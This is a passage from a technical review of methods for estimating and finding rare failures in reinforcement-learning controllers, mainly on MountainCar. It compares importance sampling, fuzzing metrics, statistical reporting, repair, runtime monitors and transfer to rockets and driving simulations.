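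The reference rate came from 5 million random runs, only about 100 of which failed. Its standard error is 10%, so the study cannot distinguish between methods whose errors are smaller than that. Both new methods failed in early trials with high-dimensional disturbances.

Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, trace part of the difficulty to training. Earlier methods learn from weighted runs, so one run with a huge weight can dominate an update. Their method keeps a set of runs and replaces each with a new one with probability

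min(1, new weight / old weight).

It then trains the proposal on the current set, counting every run equally. Until it finds a failure, it gives near misses partial credit so that training can start. The final estimate uses every simulated run. Delecki and colleagues report that, on four systems, its estimates were more accurate than those from random testing and earlier importance sampling.

### Guarantees for a finite number of runs

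A standard error describes behavior over many runs, and with fewer runs it can mislead badly, as the second tester's interval in the two-zone example shows. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) notes that rare-event methods usually produce an estimate or an approximate interval, neither of which is a guarantee. For a guarantee, the tester also needs a bound that holds for the actual number of runs and at any point where the testing might stop.

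Extreme weights are the main obstacle to such a bound. *Geometry-informed importance sampling for rare events* (2026) therefore bounds the error only when every draw stays in a region where weights are moderate. More draws require a larger region, and enlarging it loosens the bound.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, cap the weights instead. They draw a share α of the test cases from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the operating distribution. The proposal's density is then never below (1 − α) times the operating density, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). Statisticians call this a *defensive mixture*. With confidence 1 − δ, the true failure rate is at most

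estimate + √(2V ln(2/δ)/N) + 7W ln(2/δ) / (3(N − 1)),

where V is the sample variance of the weighted results.

The second tester used such a mixture, with α = 0.8 and W = 5. For 1,000 runs and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.043, so the bound guarantees only that the failure rate is below about 4.3%. This is true but nearly useless. A thousand random runs without a failure would give a tighter bound of 0.3%.

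The problem is general because, at 95% confidence, the bound's last term is at least 8.6/N even if the weights barely vary, while the rule of three gives 3/N. With an even mixture, it takes over a million runs to shrink the last term alone to 1.6 in 100,000. The bound is therefore poorly suited to certifying very low failure rates, however good the estimate is.

The method works better for more frequent failures, where chance variation in the number of failures limits random testing. Dietrich and colleagues tested it on a cruise-control system that failed from 0.85% of starts. The gap between their bound and the true rate shrank as 1/N, where N is the number of runs, compared with 1/√N for random testing. On a simulated quadrotor with a failure rate of about 1.37%, a million runs gave a bound of 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from random testing, both at 99.9999% confidence. The gain was small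 partly because their model of the failure region missed some failures, so they drew only 15% of the test cases from it.

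## How are the results reported, and can they be compared?

Published results on MountainCar come in six main formats, and only some of them convert into one another.

| Format | Question | MountainCar example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | How often does the controller fail? | Lin and colleagues: 56 in 100,000 | where the failures are and whether they share a cause |
| Tests to first failure (F-measure) | How long does a search take? | Lin and colleagues: 444 tests | any failures after the first |
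| Unique crashes per time budget | How many failing tests can a method collect? | *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*: 5,861 in 12 hours | how likely those tests are in operation |
| Diversity score | How varied are the tests or crashes? | *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*: 2 clusters | how common each kind of crash is |
| Estimated probability with relative error | How close does a method come to a known failure rate? | Sinha and colleagues: 1.6 in 100,000, typical error 31% | how the method does on other failure regions |
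| Verified region | From which starts is failure impossible? | Verisig: at rest between −0.59 and −0.40 | everything outside the region |

### Which formats convert?

Under random testing, the F-measure, F, is the average wait for a first failure. After a pass, which has probability 1 − p, the search is back where it began, so

F = 1 + (1 − p) × F, which gives F = 1/p.

Lin and colleagues measured both quantities for four controllers, so the earlier MountainCar check extends to three other tasks. The last column shows each gap divided by its standard error, which accounts for random variation in both the 100,000 runs and the 20 searches.

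| Task | Failures in 100,000 | Predicted F | Observed F | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 226 | 442 | 492 | +0.5 |
| Lunar Lander | 164 | 610 | 533 | −0.5 |
| MountainCar | 56 | 1,786 | 2,177 | +0.8 |
| Humanoid | 112 | 893 | 1,261 | +1.7 |

Chance alone would produce an average at least as high as MountainCar's about one time in six. The humanoid's gap is larger, but finding one that large among four tasks is not surprising.

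Test counts can also be converted into failure rates. The 20 MountainCar searches used about 43,500 tests and ended with 20 failures, a failure rate of 0.046%. This estimate is less precise than the 0.056% from the 100,000 runs because it is based on 20 failures instead of 56.

A relative mean-square error corresponds to a number of failures, because random testing with k expected failures has a relative mean-square error of about 1/k. Sinha and colleagues achieved 0.0945 with neural bridge sampling, which matches random testing with about 10.6 expected failures. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reports 11 failures in 1,000 random runs, which gives nearly the same relative precision, but its controller failed about 700 times as often as the one Sinha and colleagues tested.

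A verified region gives only an upper bound on the failure rate, and that bound depends on the distribution of starting states. For the Verisig controller, the bound is 5% on standard starts but 100% if the starting velocity also varies, as it does in Lin and colleagues' tests.

### Why a crash count is not a failure rate

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* divides each method's unique crashes by its number of tests. Every method tested the same MountainCar controller, but this ratio ranges from 0.49% for G-Model to 1.31% for MDPFuzz. On BipedalWalker it ranges from 1.04% to 5.56%. A controller has only one failure rate under a given operating distribution. Random testing estimates that rate, except that the study discards some crashes as duplicates or possibly impossible. The other methods chose their tests differently, so their ratios don't estimate the failure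 rate.

No formula can convert these ratios into true failure rates. Suppose a guided search draws 90% of its tests from a small zone where the controller fails half the time, and the controller never fails elsewhere. Then 45% of the tests fail. The true failure rate is 0.05% if one operating run in 1,000 starts in that zone and 5% if one in ten does, but the search results would be the same in both cases.

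Importance weights could correct the estimate if the tester knew how likely the search was to generate each test. That probability is hard to calculate for a fuzzer because its choices depend on all its earlier results. A fuzzer also usually makes small changes to existing starting states, so it may be unable to reach some failures, and weighting cannot correct for tests that the search could never run.

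### How many failures are really different?

Kang and colleagues count crashes from nearly identical starting positions separately, arguing that a car may hit the same obstacle for different reasons, such as misjudging the distance or reacting too slowly. That is possible, but their rule counts both crashes even when the reason is the same.

On MountainCar, the rule puts almost no limit on the number of unique crashes. Suppose a controller fails from every starting position between −0.55 and −0.54. If the computer stores positions as 32-bit numbers, that interval contains about 168,000 different starts, all of which could count as unique crashes, though an engineer would probably call them one weakness. Rounding to four decimal places, as Xu and colleagues do, would leave about 100.

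Clustering the crashes reduces this problem, but the tester must choose the number of clusters. Xu and colleagues repeated their comparison with every number from 2 to 40. On DonkeyCar, when each method ran the test cases its predictor ranked highest, several competing predictors covered more clusters than DreamTest when there were few clusters, but DreamTest covered the most when there were many. A study that reported results for only one number of clusters could therefore have favoured either DreamTest or its competitors.

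Lin and colleagues measure how evenly the tests are spread, using an entropy estimate based on the distance from each test to its tenth-nearest neighbour. This score does not depend on whether any test fails. Random testing scored 0.0215 on both MountainCar and Lunar Lander, presumably because both have two-dimensional test cases and the researchers reused the same random numbers. Prior Random Testing, which is designed to fill gaps, scored highest on every task, as expected. Quality-diversity search scored much lower on MountainCar, although it found a first failure in less than a third as many tests as random testing.

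### Misleading averages

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* reports that MDPFuzz, quality-diversity search and SeqDivFuzz needed about one mutation per crash on MountainCar. But MDPFuzz ran 76 tests per crash, the other two ran 83, and random testing ran 109. The mutation figure probably counts only the changes that turned an original starting state into one that led to a crash, and leaves out the dozens of altered starting states that passed.

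The study also measures speed by the area under a graph of crashes found against time. A method that finds crashes steadily for 12 hours scores about six times its final total. G-Model fits this pattern, scoring 7,246 with 1,210 crashes. CureFuzz found its 1,045 crashes within four hours, so the remaining eight hours at that total should have given it at least 8,360, but its reported score is 943. The calculation apparently stopped when CureFuzz ran out of seeds, which penalised it for finishing early.

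Averages of search lengths have a different weakness, because a few very long searches can dominate them. On the humanoid, quality-diversity search needed 1,789 tests on average and Prior Random Testing 525. Lin and colleagues report an effect size of 0.59 for this comparison, which means that if we pick one search by each method at random, Prior Random Testing has only about a 59% chance of needing fewer tests. The longest quality-diversity search took 7,992 tests and alone added 400 to the average.

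Results from searches that find no failures also need careful interpretation. Lin and colleagues counted each of G-Model's 19 unsuccessful MountainCar searches as 100,000 tests and reported an average of at least 96,192 tests. If each test had the same chance of finding a failure, a better estimate of the average number of tests needed to find one would be the total number of tests divided by the number of failures found. That gives 1.9 million tests per failure, 20 times the reported minimum, although an estimate based on one failure is extremely uncertain.

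### Repeats and significance tests

The number of repeats varies between studies, as does what the researchers repeat.

| Study | Repeats | Controllers per task | Randomness during a run | Method of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | 20 | 1 | one fixed seed | one-sided rank test, effect size |
| Kang and colleagues | 5 | 1 | no details | signed-rank test, effect size |
| Sinha and colleagues | 10 | 1 or 2 | part of the test case | relative mean-square error |
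| Xu and colleagues | 10 | 1 | one run per test case | signed-rank test |
| Betten and colleagues | 5 | 20 | part of the test case | averages and standard deviations |

Five repeats per task are too few for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that Kang and colleagues used. The test pairs the results of two methods and measures whether the differences favour one of them. Even if one method wins all five pairs, the two-sided p-value is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, above their limit of 0.05. They could therefore find significant differences only by combining the three tasks into 15 pairs. If they ranked differences in raw crash counts, BipedalWalker would dominate the comparison of MDPFuzz with random testing, because the methods differ by thousands of crashes on that task and by little more than a hundred on the other two.

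A one-sided test can hide the fact that a method did worse than its competitor. Lin and colleagues tested only whether Prior Random Testing needed fewer tests than each competitor. For MDPFuzz on MountainCar, they report a p-value of 1.00, which a reader could mistake for no difference. The effect size of 0.19 shows that MDPFuzz usually needed fewer tests, not counting its preparation. A two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.001 in MDPFuzz's favour.

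Repeated runs can also leave most of the experiment unchanged. When Xu and colleagues tested their predictors on unfamiliar test cases, they changed only the random seed used to train the predictor between runs. One competitor, a polynomial model, got exactly the same score in all ten runs. A significant difference in this experiment suggests that retraining DreamTest would not change the result, but using a different controller still might.

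Small differences between repeats do not guarantee that a result will hold up in a new experiment. Kang and colleagues report two sets of BipedalWalker crash counts, both from 12-hour sessions. The second set comes from a later experiment, before they retrained the controller.

| Method | Main comparison | Later experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8,026 | 4,399 |
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 8,952 |
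| Quality-diversity | 7,330 | 2,418 |

Across repeats of the main comparison, random testing's count had a standard deviation of only 0.9%, but the count was 45% lower in the later experiment. MDPFuzz's lead over random testing grew from 49% to 103%, and the study does not explain the change. MDPFuzz had the higher count both times, but the size of its lead is much less certain than the small variation across repeats suggests.

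### One controller or many?

Repeating a search on the same controller shows how much its results depend on luck, but not whether the method would do as well on another controller, even one trained by the same program with a different random seed.

Betten and colleagues measured how much learned controllers differ. They trained more than 100 for each of four simple Atari-style games and used MDPFuzz to find failures in the best one. A failure meant the game ended within ten steps of the chosen state. They ran the selected test cases on 20 other strong controllers. On average, these controllers failed 88% of the cases in Space Invaders but only 24% in Breakout, so most Breakout failures were specific to the controller that MDPFuzz had tested.

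If a method's measured advantage varies between controllers with standard deviation a, and between searches on the same controller with standard deviation b, the standard error of its average advantage is

√(a²/C + b²/(C × R)),

where C is the number of controllers and R the number of searches on each. More searches reduce only the second term. For example, if a and b are both 0.5, 20 searches on one controller give a standard error of 0.51. Two searches on each of ten controllers give 0.19 for the same number of searches. Training ten controllers costs more, but on MountainCar the extra cost is small.

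Sinha and colleagues tested two rockets that differed only in the strength of their booster thrusters. On the stronger rocket, the unwarped version of neural bridge sampling had less than half the error of splitting, but on the weaker one it had more than twice the error. With ten trials each, either difference could be chance, but researchers who tested only one rocket might have reached opposite conclusions about which method was more accurate, depending on which rocket they chose.

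Lin and colleagues examined nine controllers, three for each of three tasks, to see where they failed. Each task had clusters of failures near the starting states expected to be hard, whichever algorithm had trained the controller. This suggests that their guesses about hard starts apply to other controllers. They did not repeat the comparison of search methods on all nine, so it is unclear how much the advantage of Prior Random Testing would vary between controllers.

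### Preparation and uncertain reference values

Leaving preparation out of a comparison can change which method looks best, as it did for MDPFuzz on MountainCar. Xu and colleagues allowed each method 50 simulator runs and reported training time separately. Training one DreamTest model for the parking task takes about 20 minutes, so the ten-model version takes about 200 minutes. If a simulation took ten seconds, random testing could complete 1,200 runs in that time and, at the rate they observed, would find about 12 new failures, compared with 14.5 for the best DreamTest search. DreamTest's advantage would be much larger if simulations were slower or the tester reused the trained models for many searches.

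The reference value can be uncertain too. Sinha and colleagues used 2 million random runs for each CarRacing controller. At the failure rates they report, that is about 50 failures for one controller and 19 for the other, which gives standard errors of 14% and 23% of the estimated rates. Because of this uncertainty, they reported only how much each method's estimates varied, not how far the average was from the true rate, so a method that always returned half the true rate would get a perfect score.

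### What a report should contain

A reader needs enough information to reproduce the failure rate, judge its uncertainty and see how much computation a search used. The list below gives the minimum, filled in for Prior Random Testing's MountainCar result in Lin and colleagues.

| Item | Reported | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Task version | "continuous" | the description has three discrete actions and a reward of −1 per step |
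| Controller | one network, trained with the TQC algorithm | how many controllers the researchers trained and rejected |
| Failure event | more than 200 steps to the flag | – |
| Operating distribution | positions −1 to 0, velocities −0.05 to 0.05 | whether all starts in this range are equally likely |
| Validity | the hardest start is solvable; a second controller is available for checking failures | – |
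| Failure rate | 56 in 100,000 random runs | confidence interval (0.042% to 0.073%) |
| Randomness during runs | one fixed seed | – |
| Search result | average of 444 tests and 2.2 seconds over 20 searches | spread of the 20 results |
| Location of failures | mostly near position −0.3 and zero velocity | number of separate failure regions |
| Baseline | random testing: 2,177 tests, effect size 0.79 | – |
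| Preparation | a person's guess about the hardest start | how the researchers chose the method's settings |
| Other controllers | failure maps for three training algorithms | search results for each controller |

The most serious gap is the conflicting information about which version of the task was used. The standard continuous car has an engine 50% stronger than the discrete one, so the same start can be much easier in one version than in the other. TQC is designed for continuous actions, which supports the "continuous" label, but the reward and the 200-step limit match the discrete task. Lin and colleagues may have combined features of both, and anyone repeating the experiment would have to check their published code.

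## What are found failures used for?

Developers can use failing runs to retrain the controller, adjust its weights directly, build a monitor that warns of future failures, or look for their cause. The same tests may also expose weaknesses in other controllers.

### Retraining on crashes

In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang and colleagues retrained a controller on the crashes that each testing method found. They used BipedalWalker because they expected retraining on a task as simple as MountainCar to overfit, and retraining on CARLA would have taken over a month.

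They split the crashing runs into single steps, each recording a state, an action and its result. They mixed 10,000 of these steps with 90,000 from the original training data and made each crash step ten times as likely to be selected as an original one. Crash steps made up about 53% (100,000/190,000) of the steps selected for retraining. After 50,000 small updates, each method had another 12 hours to find crashes.

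| Source of the crashes | Found by the same method, before and after | Change | Found by random testing afterwards (4,399 before) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 4,399 → 4,044 | −8.1% | 4,044 | −8.1% |
| MDPFuzz | 8,952 → 7,203 | −19.5% | 3,927 | −10.7% |
| CureFuzz | 804 → 804 | 0% | 6,502 | +47.8% |
| G-Model | 773 → 664 | −14.1% | 5,613 | +27.6% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 85 → 75 | −11.8% | 3,629 | −17.5% |
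| Quality-diversity | 2,418 → 1,414 | −41.5% | 5,062 | +15.1% |

Quality-diversity search appears to give the best result if the same method also does the retesting. But random testing found 15% more crashes in that controller than before, so retraining had mainly taught it to pass one method's tests. SeqDivFuzz supplied only 85 crashes, yet its controller improved against all six methods, by between 2% and 79.5%. (The study's text gives the lower figure as 17.5%, which doesn't match its table.)

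These changes are hard to trust because random testing's count fell 45% before any retraining, with no explanation, and that drop is about as large as the biggest changes in the table.

Kang and colleagues also checked for regressions, which are tests that the controller used to pass and now fails. They re-ran 1,000 random tests, of which the original controller had failed 16. Between 0.9% and 2.0% of the tests were regressions, depending on the source of the crashes. Combining these figures with the new failure rates shows how many old failures disappeared:

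| Source of the crashes | Old failures fixed | New failures | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 10 of 16 | 20 | 26 |
| MDPFuzz | 12 of 16 | 9 | 13 |
| CureFuzz | 12 of 16 | 13 | 17 |
| G-Model | 14 of 16 | 11 | 13 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 14 of 16 | 14 | 16 |
| Quality-diversity | 12 of 16 | 15 | 19 |

Retraining fixed most of the old failures but created about as many new ones. Chance could explain every change in the total number of failures. The study also lacks a controller retrained on ordinary steps alone, which would show how many results change after any small adjustment to the weights.

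### Repair that protects what works

In *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works*, Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent regressions by rejecting any change that breaks a region already proved safe. Their MountainCar controller had to reach position 0.45 within 110 steps. They divided the starting positions and velocities into 900 regions and used Verisig to prove 366 of them safe. They also simulated 100 starts per region and found failures in 523 regions. The remaining 11 had neither a proof nor a known failure.

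The repair works as follows:

1. Pick the failing region that is closest to passing.
2. Add a small random number to every weight in the network.
3. Score the new network by its average robustness in the failing region plus the average logarithm of its robustness in the protected regions.
4. Reject the change if any sampled start in a protected region now fails. Otherwise accept it if the score improves, and occasionally if it gets slightly worse, so that the search doesn't get stuck.
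5. After 100 attempts, add any repaired regions to the protected set and pick the next failing region.

Robustness here is the car's furthest position minus 0.45. Because of the logarithm, losing a given amount of safety margin subtracts more points when little margin is left. A drop from 0.10 to 0.05 subtracts 0.7 points, while a drop from 0.010 to 0.001 subtracts 2.3.

Verisig runs only before and after the repair, because checking one region takes about 33 minutes and checking all 900 regions takes about 12 hours on 40 processors.

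| | Proved safe | No failure found, no proof | Failure found | Proved regions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 366 | 11 | 523 | – |
| Repair without protection | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 |
| Repair with protection | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 |

The protected repair fixed 123 of the 523 failing regions (23.5%) and kept every proof. Without protection, the repair fixed 189 but lost the proofs for 29 regions. On an underwater vehicle, both versions fixed 81.4% of the failing regions, so protection does not always reduce the number of repairs.

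Lu and colleagues' counts suggest that their repair introduces new errors, although they say it does not. Fixing 123 of 523 failing regions should leave 400, but the table shows 410. None of the regions with a proof failed, so the extra ten must come from the 11 regions without one, which the method does not protect. Either the repair caused these failures or the first 100 samples missed them.

Some of the 410 regions may contain starts from which no controller can arrive within 110 steps.

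### Warnings during a run

A monitor watches the controller in operation and raises an alarm early enough for a person or a backup system to take over. SMARLA, a monitor by Zolfagharian and colleagues, predicts whether the car in MountainCar will cross the left border, which their modified simulator treats as a safety violation.

Like STARLA, SMARLA groups states by their Q-values, but it uses smaller buckets (size 5), which give 13,171 abstract states on MountainCar. At each step of a run, it updates a list of the abstract states visited so far. A random forest uses this list to estimate the probability of a violation, and the variation among its trees' predictions gives a 95% interval around that estimate. The tester can choose to raise an alarm when the upper bound, the estimate or the lower bound reaches 50%.

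Zolfagharian and colleagues tried all three rules on 1,000 new runs, 132 of which crossed the border:

| Alarm when 50% is reached by | Average step of alarm | Average steps left | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the interval | 21 | 74 | 2 |
| Probability itself | 33 | 63 | 1 |
| Bottom of the interval | 44 | 51 | 1 |

With the first rule, SMARLA predicted all 132 violations, and even its latest warning came with 57 steps left. The researchers let every run continue to the end, so they did not measure how many violations the warnings could have prevented.

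This prediction is unusually easy in MountainCar because, with a deterministic controller, the starting position alone determines whether the car will cross the border. A table of starting positions could give the warning at step 0. The violations also seem to be very similar, since the reported times all fit runs of about 96 steps.

Highway Driving, a task with other traffic, was harder. SMARLA caught 40 of 59 collisions and raised 46 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms were wrong. On average, its warnings came only three steps before the collision.

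### Why accuracy says little about rare failures

SMARLA raised 2 false alarms in 868 safe MountainCar runs, a rate of 0.23%. Suppose that it kept this rate and still caught every violation on controllers that fail less often. In 100,000 runs, it would do as follows:

| Failure rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct | Accuracy of SMARLA | Accuracy of a monitor that never sounds |
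|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13.2% (SMARLA's test) | 13,200 | 200 | 98.5% | 99.8% | 86.8% |
| 1.1% | 1,100 | 228 | 83% | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| 56 in 100,000 | 56 | 230 | 20% | 99.8% | 99.94% |
| 1.6 in 100,000 | 1.6 | 230 | 0.7% | 99.8% | 99.998% |

The last two failure rates are for the controllers that Lin and colleagues and Sinha and colleagues tested. At both rates, a monitor that never raised an alarm would be more accurate than SMARLA, although it would miss every failure. SMARLA would still be 99.8% accurate, but in the last row only about one in 145 of its alarms would be correct. Two false alarms are also too few to estimate the false-alarm rate precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 0.03% to 0.8%.

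The monitors in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* need the same caution. Kang and colleagues trained one classifier on BipedalWalker crashes from each of the six testing methods, then tested each classifier on crashes from every method. Accuracy exceeded 95% in 27 of the 36 combinations and never fell below 93%. But crashes made up 30% of the data, whereas the original controller failed in only 1.6% of random runs. At that failure rate, a monitor that never predicts a crash would be 98.4% accurate in operation.

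The classifier's task was also easier than SMARLA's. It had to distinguish the last 25 steps before each crash, when the robot may already have been falling, from 25 random steps of a successful run. This test does not show how early the classifier could give a warning.

In operation, the classifier would have to judge 12 separate such stretches in a 300-step run. With a typical false-alarm rate of 0.24% per stretch, about 2.8% of safe runs would set off an alarm if the errors were independent. In 1,000 runs, there would be about 28 false alarms and at most 16 correct ones.

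### Checking whether a proof still applies

SMARLA learns from past failures, whereas Ruchkin and colleagues monitor the assumptions behind a proof. They extended the verification of the Verisig controller to cover noisy sensors, then tested it on a mix of normal hills and steeper ones that the proof does not cover.

One monitor estimates the probability that the starting position and sensor errors lie within the verified range. It simulates many combinations of the two and gives more weight to those that match the observations. A second monitor checks whether the assumed physics could have produced the last six observations. The proof holds only if both assumptions do, so the simplest combined monitor multiplies the two confidences. For example, 0.9 and 0.6 give 0.54.

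Ruchkin and colleagues used the area under the curve to measure how well each monitor separated runs that arrived on time from those that did not. This is the probability that a random moment from a successful run gets a higher confidence than one from a failed run. Guessing scores 0.5, and the share of failures does not affect the expected score. Over 2,002 runs, the separate monitors scored 0.70 and 0.67, and the product of their confidences scored 0.78.

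Even perfect monitoring of the proof's assumptions would cause some false alarms, because the car still arrived on time in 18% of cases where at least one assumption was false.

Overconfidence is more dangerous than underconfidence. The combined monitor overstated the chance of success by 18 percentage points in its worst confidence range. Penalizing overconfidence more heavily when calibrating the separate monitors barely helped on MountainCar. A logistic regression trained on both monitors' outputs removed the overconfidence, though its area under the curve was slightly lower, at 0.76. Training it requires outputs from both monitors on the same runs.

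### Explaining a failure

An engineer cannot tell from a warning what to fix. *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring* (Zolfagharian, 2024) also extracts rules from the faulty episodes that STARLA generates and evaluates how accurately the rules predict faults on CartPole and MountainCar. An invented example of such a rule, using STARLA's abstract states, is "a run that visits state 12 and never visits state 40 will fail".

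An accurate rule is not always a useful explanation. Every car that crosses the left border first passes through states near the border, so a rule based on those states would predict the failure without explaining why the car went there. The engineer would also have to translate the abstract states back into positions and velocities.

In *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025) look for the causes of failures. They represent the system as a tree of possible states with a probability on each branch. They count an event as a cause if failure is more probable with it than in comparable runs without it.

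Their small MountainCar example begins at position 0. Noise then sends the car to one of two states with equal probability:

- *Position 0.3, velocity 0.01, pushing right.* The car fails from here with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Multiplying by the 0.5 chance of getting here gives 0.345.
- *Position 0.4, velocity 0.03, coasting.* The car fails from here with probability 0.3, which gives 0.15 after the same multiplication.

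Since 0.345 is greater than 0.15, the method identifies the first state as the cause. The example is schematic, because the car in MountainCar cannot move 0.3 in one step.

The calculation also mixes how dangerous a state is with how often it occurs. If the car reached the first state only 20% of the time, the two numbers would be 0.138 and 0.24. The first state would no longer count as a cause, although it would still more than double the risk of failure.

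Rafieioskouei and colleagues report how long the search for causes took for a trained MountainCar controller, but not which causes it found. Grouping similar states cut the search time for their largest model, which has 27,547 states, from 18.4 to 1.2 seconds. They drew the branch probabilities at random, so any causes found would partly depend on those random values.

In an F-16 autopilot example, the aircraft had to climb from 1,000 to 1,400 feet. The method identified the cause of the failure as a state in which the aircraft had climbed too quickly. The autopilot then corrected sharply, which broke the limit on vertical acceleration. An engineer could use this explanation to make the correction gentler.

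### Do the tests work on other controllers?

Finding failures takes a lot of computation, so a developer who trains many controllers would like to reuse the tests. In the Atari-style games that Betten and colleagues studied, 20 other controllers failed 24% of the tests that one controller had failed in Breakout, 42% in Asterix, 50% in Seaquest and 88% in Space Invaders.

The researchers then used 15 controllers to choose more widely useful tests, preferring passable tests that more of the 15 failed. This raised the failure rate among the 20 evaluation controllers by about 5 to 17 percentage points, with the largest increase in Breakout. Each additional selecting controller requires the same amount of extra testing but brings a smaller benefit than the one before.

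Choosing only the hardest tests can produce a repetitive collection. In Space Invaders, the 2,500 hardest tests led to an average of 2.3 distinct states per test. Betten and colleagues therefore grouped the tests by how differently the controllers behaved and how confident they were, then kept the hardest test from each group, which raised the average to about 31.

Lin and colleagues found that controllers from three training algorithms failed near similar starting states. They did not study MountainCar, but some tests would probably transfer between controllers there. A reusable collection of tests is best suited to finding common weaknesses early in development.

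## Do results on MountainCar carry over to real machines?

A failure rate measured on MountainCar applies to one controller in one simulated valley, and engineers don't need it. Evidence about testing methods could carry over to real machines. A method that counts rare failures accurately on MountainCar might also do so for a rocket or a car, and a controller that passes its tests in a simulator might behave as well on hardware.

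### Rockets and racing cars

Sinha and colleagues also tried neural bridge sampling, their method for estimating rare failure probabilities, on two larger tasks. In one, a rocket steered by a conventional control law rather than a learned one must land within 15 metres of the centre of a pad in gusty wind. Stronger thrusters make the landing safer but reduce the payload, so an engineer would want to know whether a design fails more than once in 100,000 landings.

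The rocket design with stronger thrusters failed 2.3 times in 100,000, and the design with weaker thrusters failed 24 times in 100,000. With at most 100,000 simulations per estimate, random testing and neural bridge sampling both showed that the weaker design's failure rate was over the limit. Only neural bridge sampling showed with confidence that the stronger design's rate was too.

In the other task, CarRacing, a test case is 24 numbers that determine the shape of the track. The table gives each method's relative mean-square error. For CarRacing, this error includes only the variation between estimates, because the true rates are uncertain.

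| Task | Numbers per test case | Failures per 100,000 | Random testing | Splitting | Neural bridge sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | 2 | 1.6 | 0.24 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| Stronger rocket | 100 | 2.3 | 1.10 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Weaker rocket | 100 | 24 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| CarRacing, first agent | 24 | 2.5 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 0.23 |
| CarRacing, second agent | 24 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.12 |

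Neural bridge sampling had the lowest error on all five problems, so its MountainCar result carried over. Splitting's result did not, since its error on MountainCar was about 17 times its error on the stronger rocket, even though the rocket's test cases have 50 times as many dimensions. A researcher who had tried splitting only on MountainCar would have rejected a method that was 34 times more accurate than random testing on that rocket. The shape of the failure region evidently affected splitting's error more than the number of dimensions did.

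The two racing agents are learned controllers that steer from images. Over 2 million runs, their average rewards were 903 and 899, with standard deviations of 49 and 46. A failure was a run with a reward of 150 or less. The agent with the slightly higher average failed about 2.6 times as often, so a developer who chose by average reward would have picked the less reliable agent. The ratio is based on roughly 50 failures against 19, so the true ratio is probably between 1.6 and 4.5.

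### Driving among other cars

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, simulated the tested car and five others on a 2-kilometre stretch of the I-80 highway in California. Neural networks trained on recorded traffic drove the other five. Each test case set the starting positions, angles and speeds of all six cars, along with 404 network weights that determined how those five cars behaved.

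The safety score was the shortest time to collision during the run, measured from the centre of the tested car. The side of a car is closer to its centre than the front or back is, so sideswipes got lower scores and looked worse than head-on or rear-end collisions.

At the strictest threshold, 1.3 million random runs gave a failure rate of 1.24 in 100,000, with a standard error of 0.31. The researchers then used the cross-entropy method to learn a more dangerous distribution of traffic, in which other cars boxed in the tested car and the cars behind it drove 20% faster. The standard error was 0.89 in 100,000 with 100,000 runs from this distribution and 1.41 with the same number of random runs.

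O'Kelly and colleagues report that their cross-entropy method produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as random testing. But learning the sampling distribution took 100 rounds of 5,000 runs. With those 500,000 runs added, random testing would have had a standard error of about 0.45 in 100,000, half that of the cross-entropy method. The method did better on a second controller, which steered from camera images. Those simulations were about 15 times slower, so the researchers used only 20,000 runs for learning. Even with those runs counted, the cross-entropy method had a smaller standard error than random testing at all but the loosest of the four thresholds. Its estimates were also lower than random testing's at all four, so it may have missed some kinds of accident.

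More recent work uses diffusion models to generate failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Wang, Schlichting and colleagues (2025) simulated a car crossing an intersection while another car approached from one of four directions. The tested car detected the other car through a noisy sensor. The researchers repeatedly trained a diffusion model on the sequences of sensor errors that had come closest to causing a collision, and it learned to produce sequences that caused one.

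To check the results, the researchers ran random tests on a computer cluster for three weeks.

| Other car comes from | Random runs | Collisions | Collisions per million runs | Diffusion samples that collided | Cross-entropy samples that collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 707.2 million | 1,028 | 1.45 | 21.3% | 0% |
| West | 50 million | 1,083 | 21.7 | 0.94% | 0.69% |
| East | 11 million | 1,017 | 92.5 | 1.60% | 1.38% |
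| North | 2.5 million | 1,892 | 757 | 0.48% | 1.30% |

The diffusion model helped most where collisions were rarest. It also reproduced more of the variety among the true collisions, scoring between 0.43 and 0.90 on a coverage scale from 0 to 1, while the cross-entropy method scored at most 0.48.

The diffusion model generates failures but does not estimate how likely they are. The collision rates in the table do not reflect a real sensor, because Wang and colleagues chose the noise level to produce a reasonable number of failures. The printed formula gives the noise a standard deviation of 2.6 units in a simulator whose lanes are 0.04 units wide, so either the formula contains a mistake or the car's sensor readings were almost useless.

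### A stunt controller outside its training conditions

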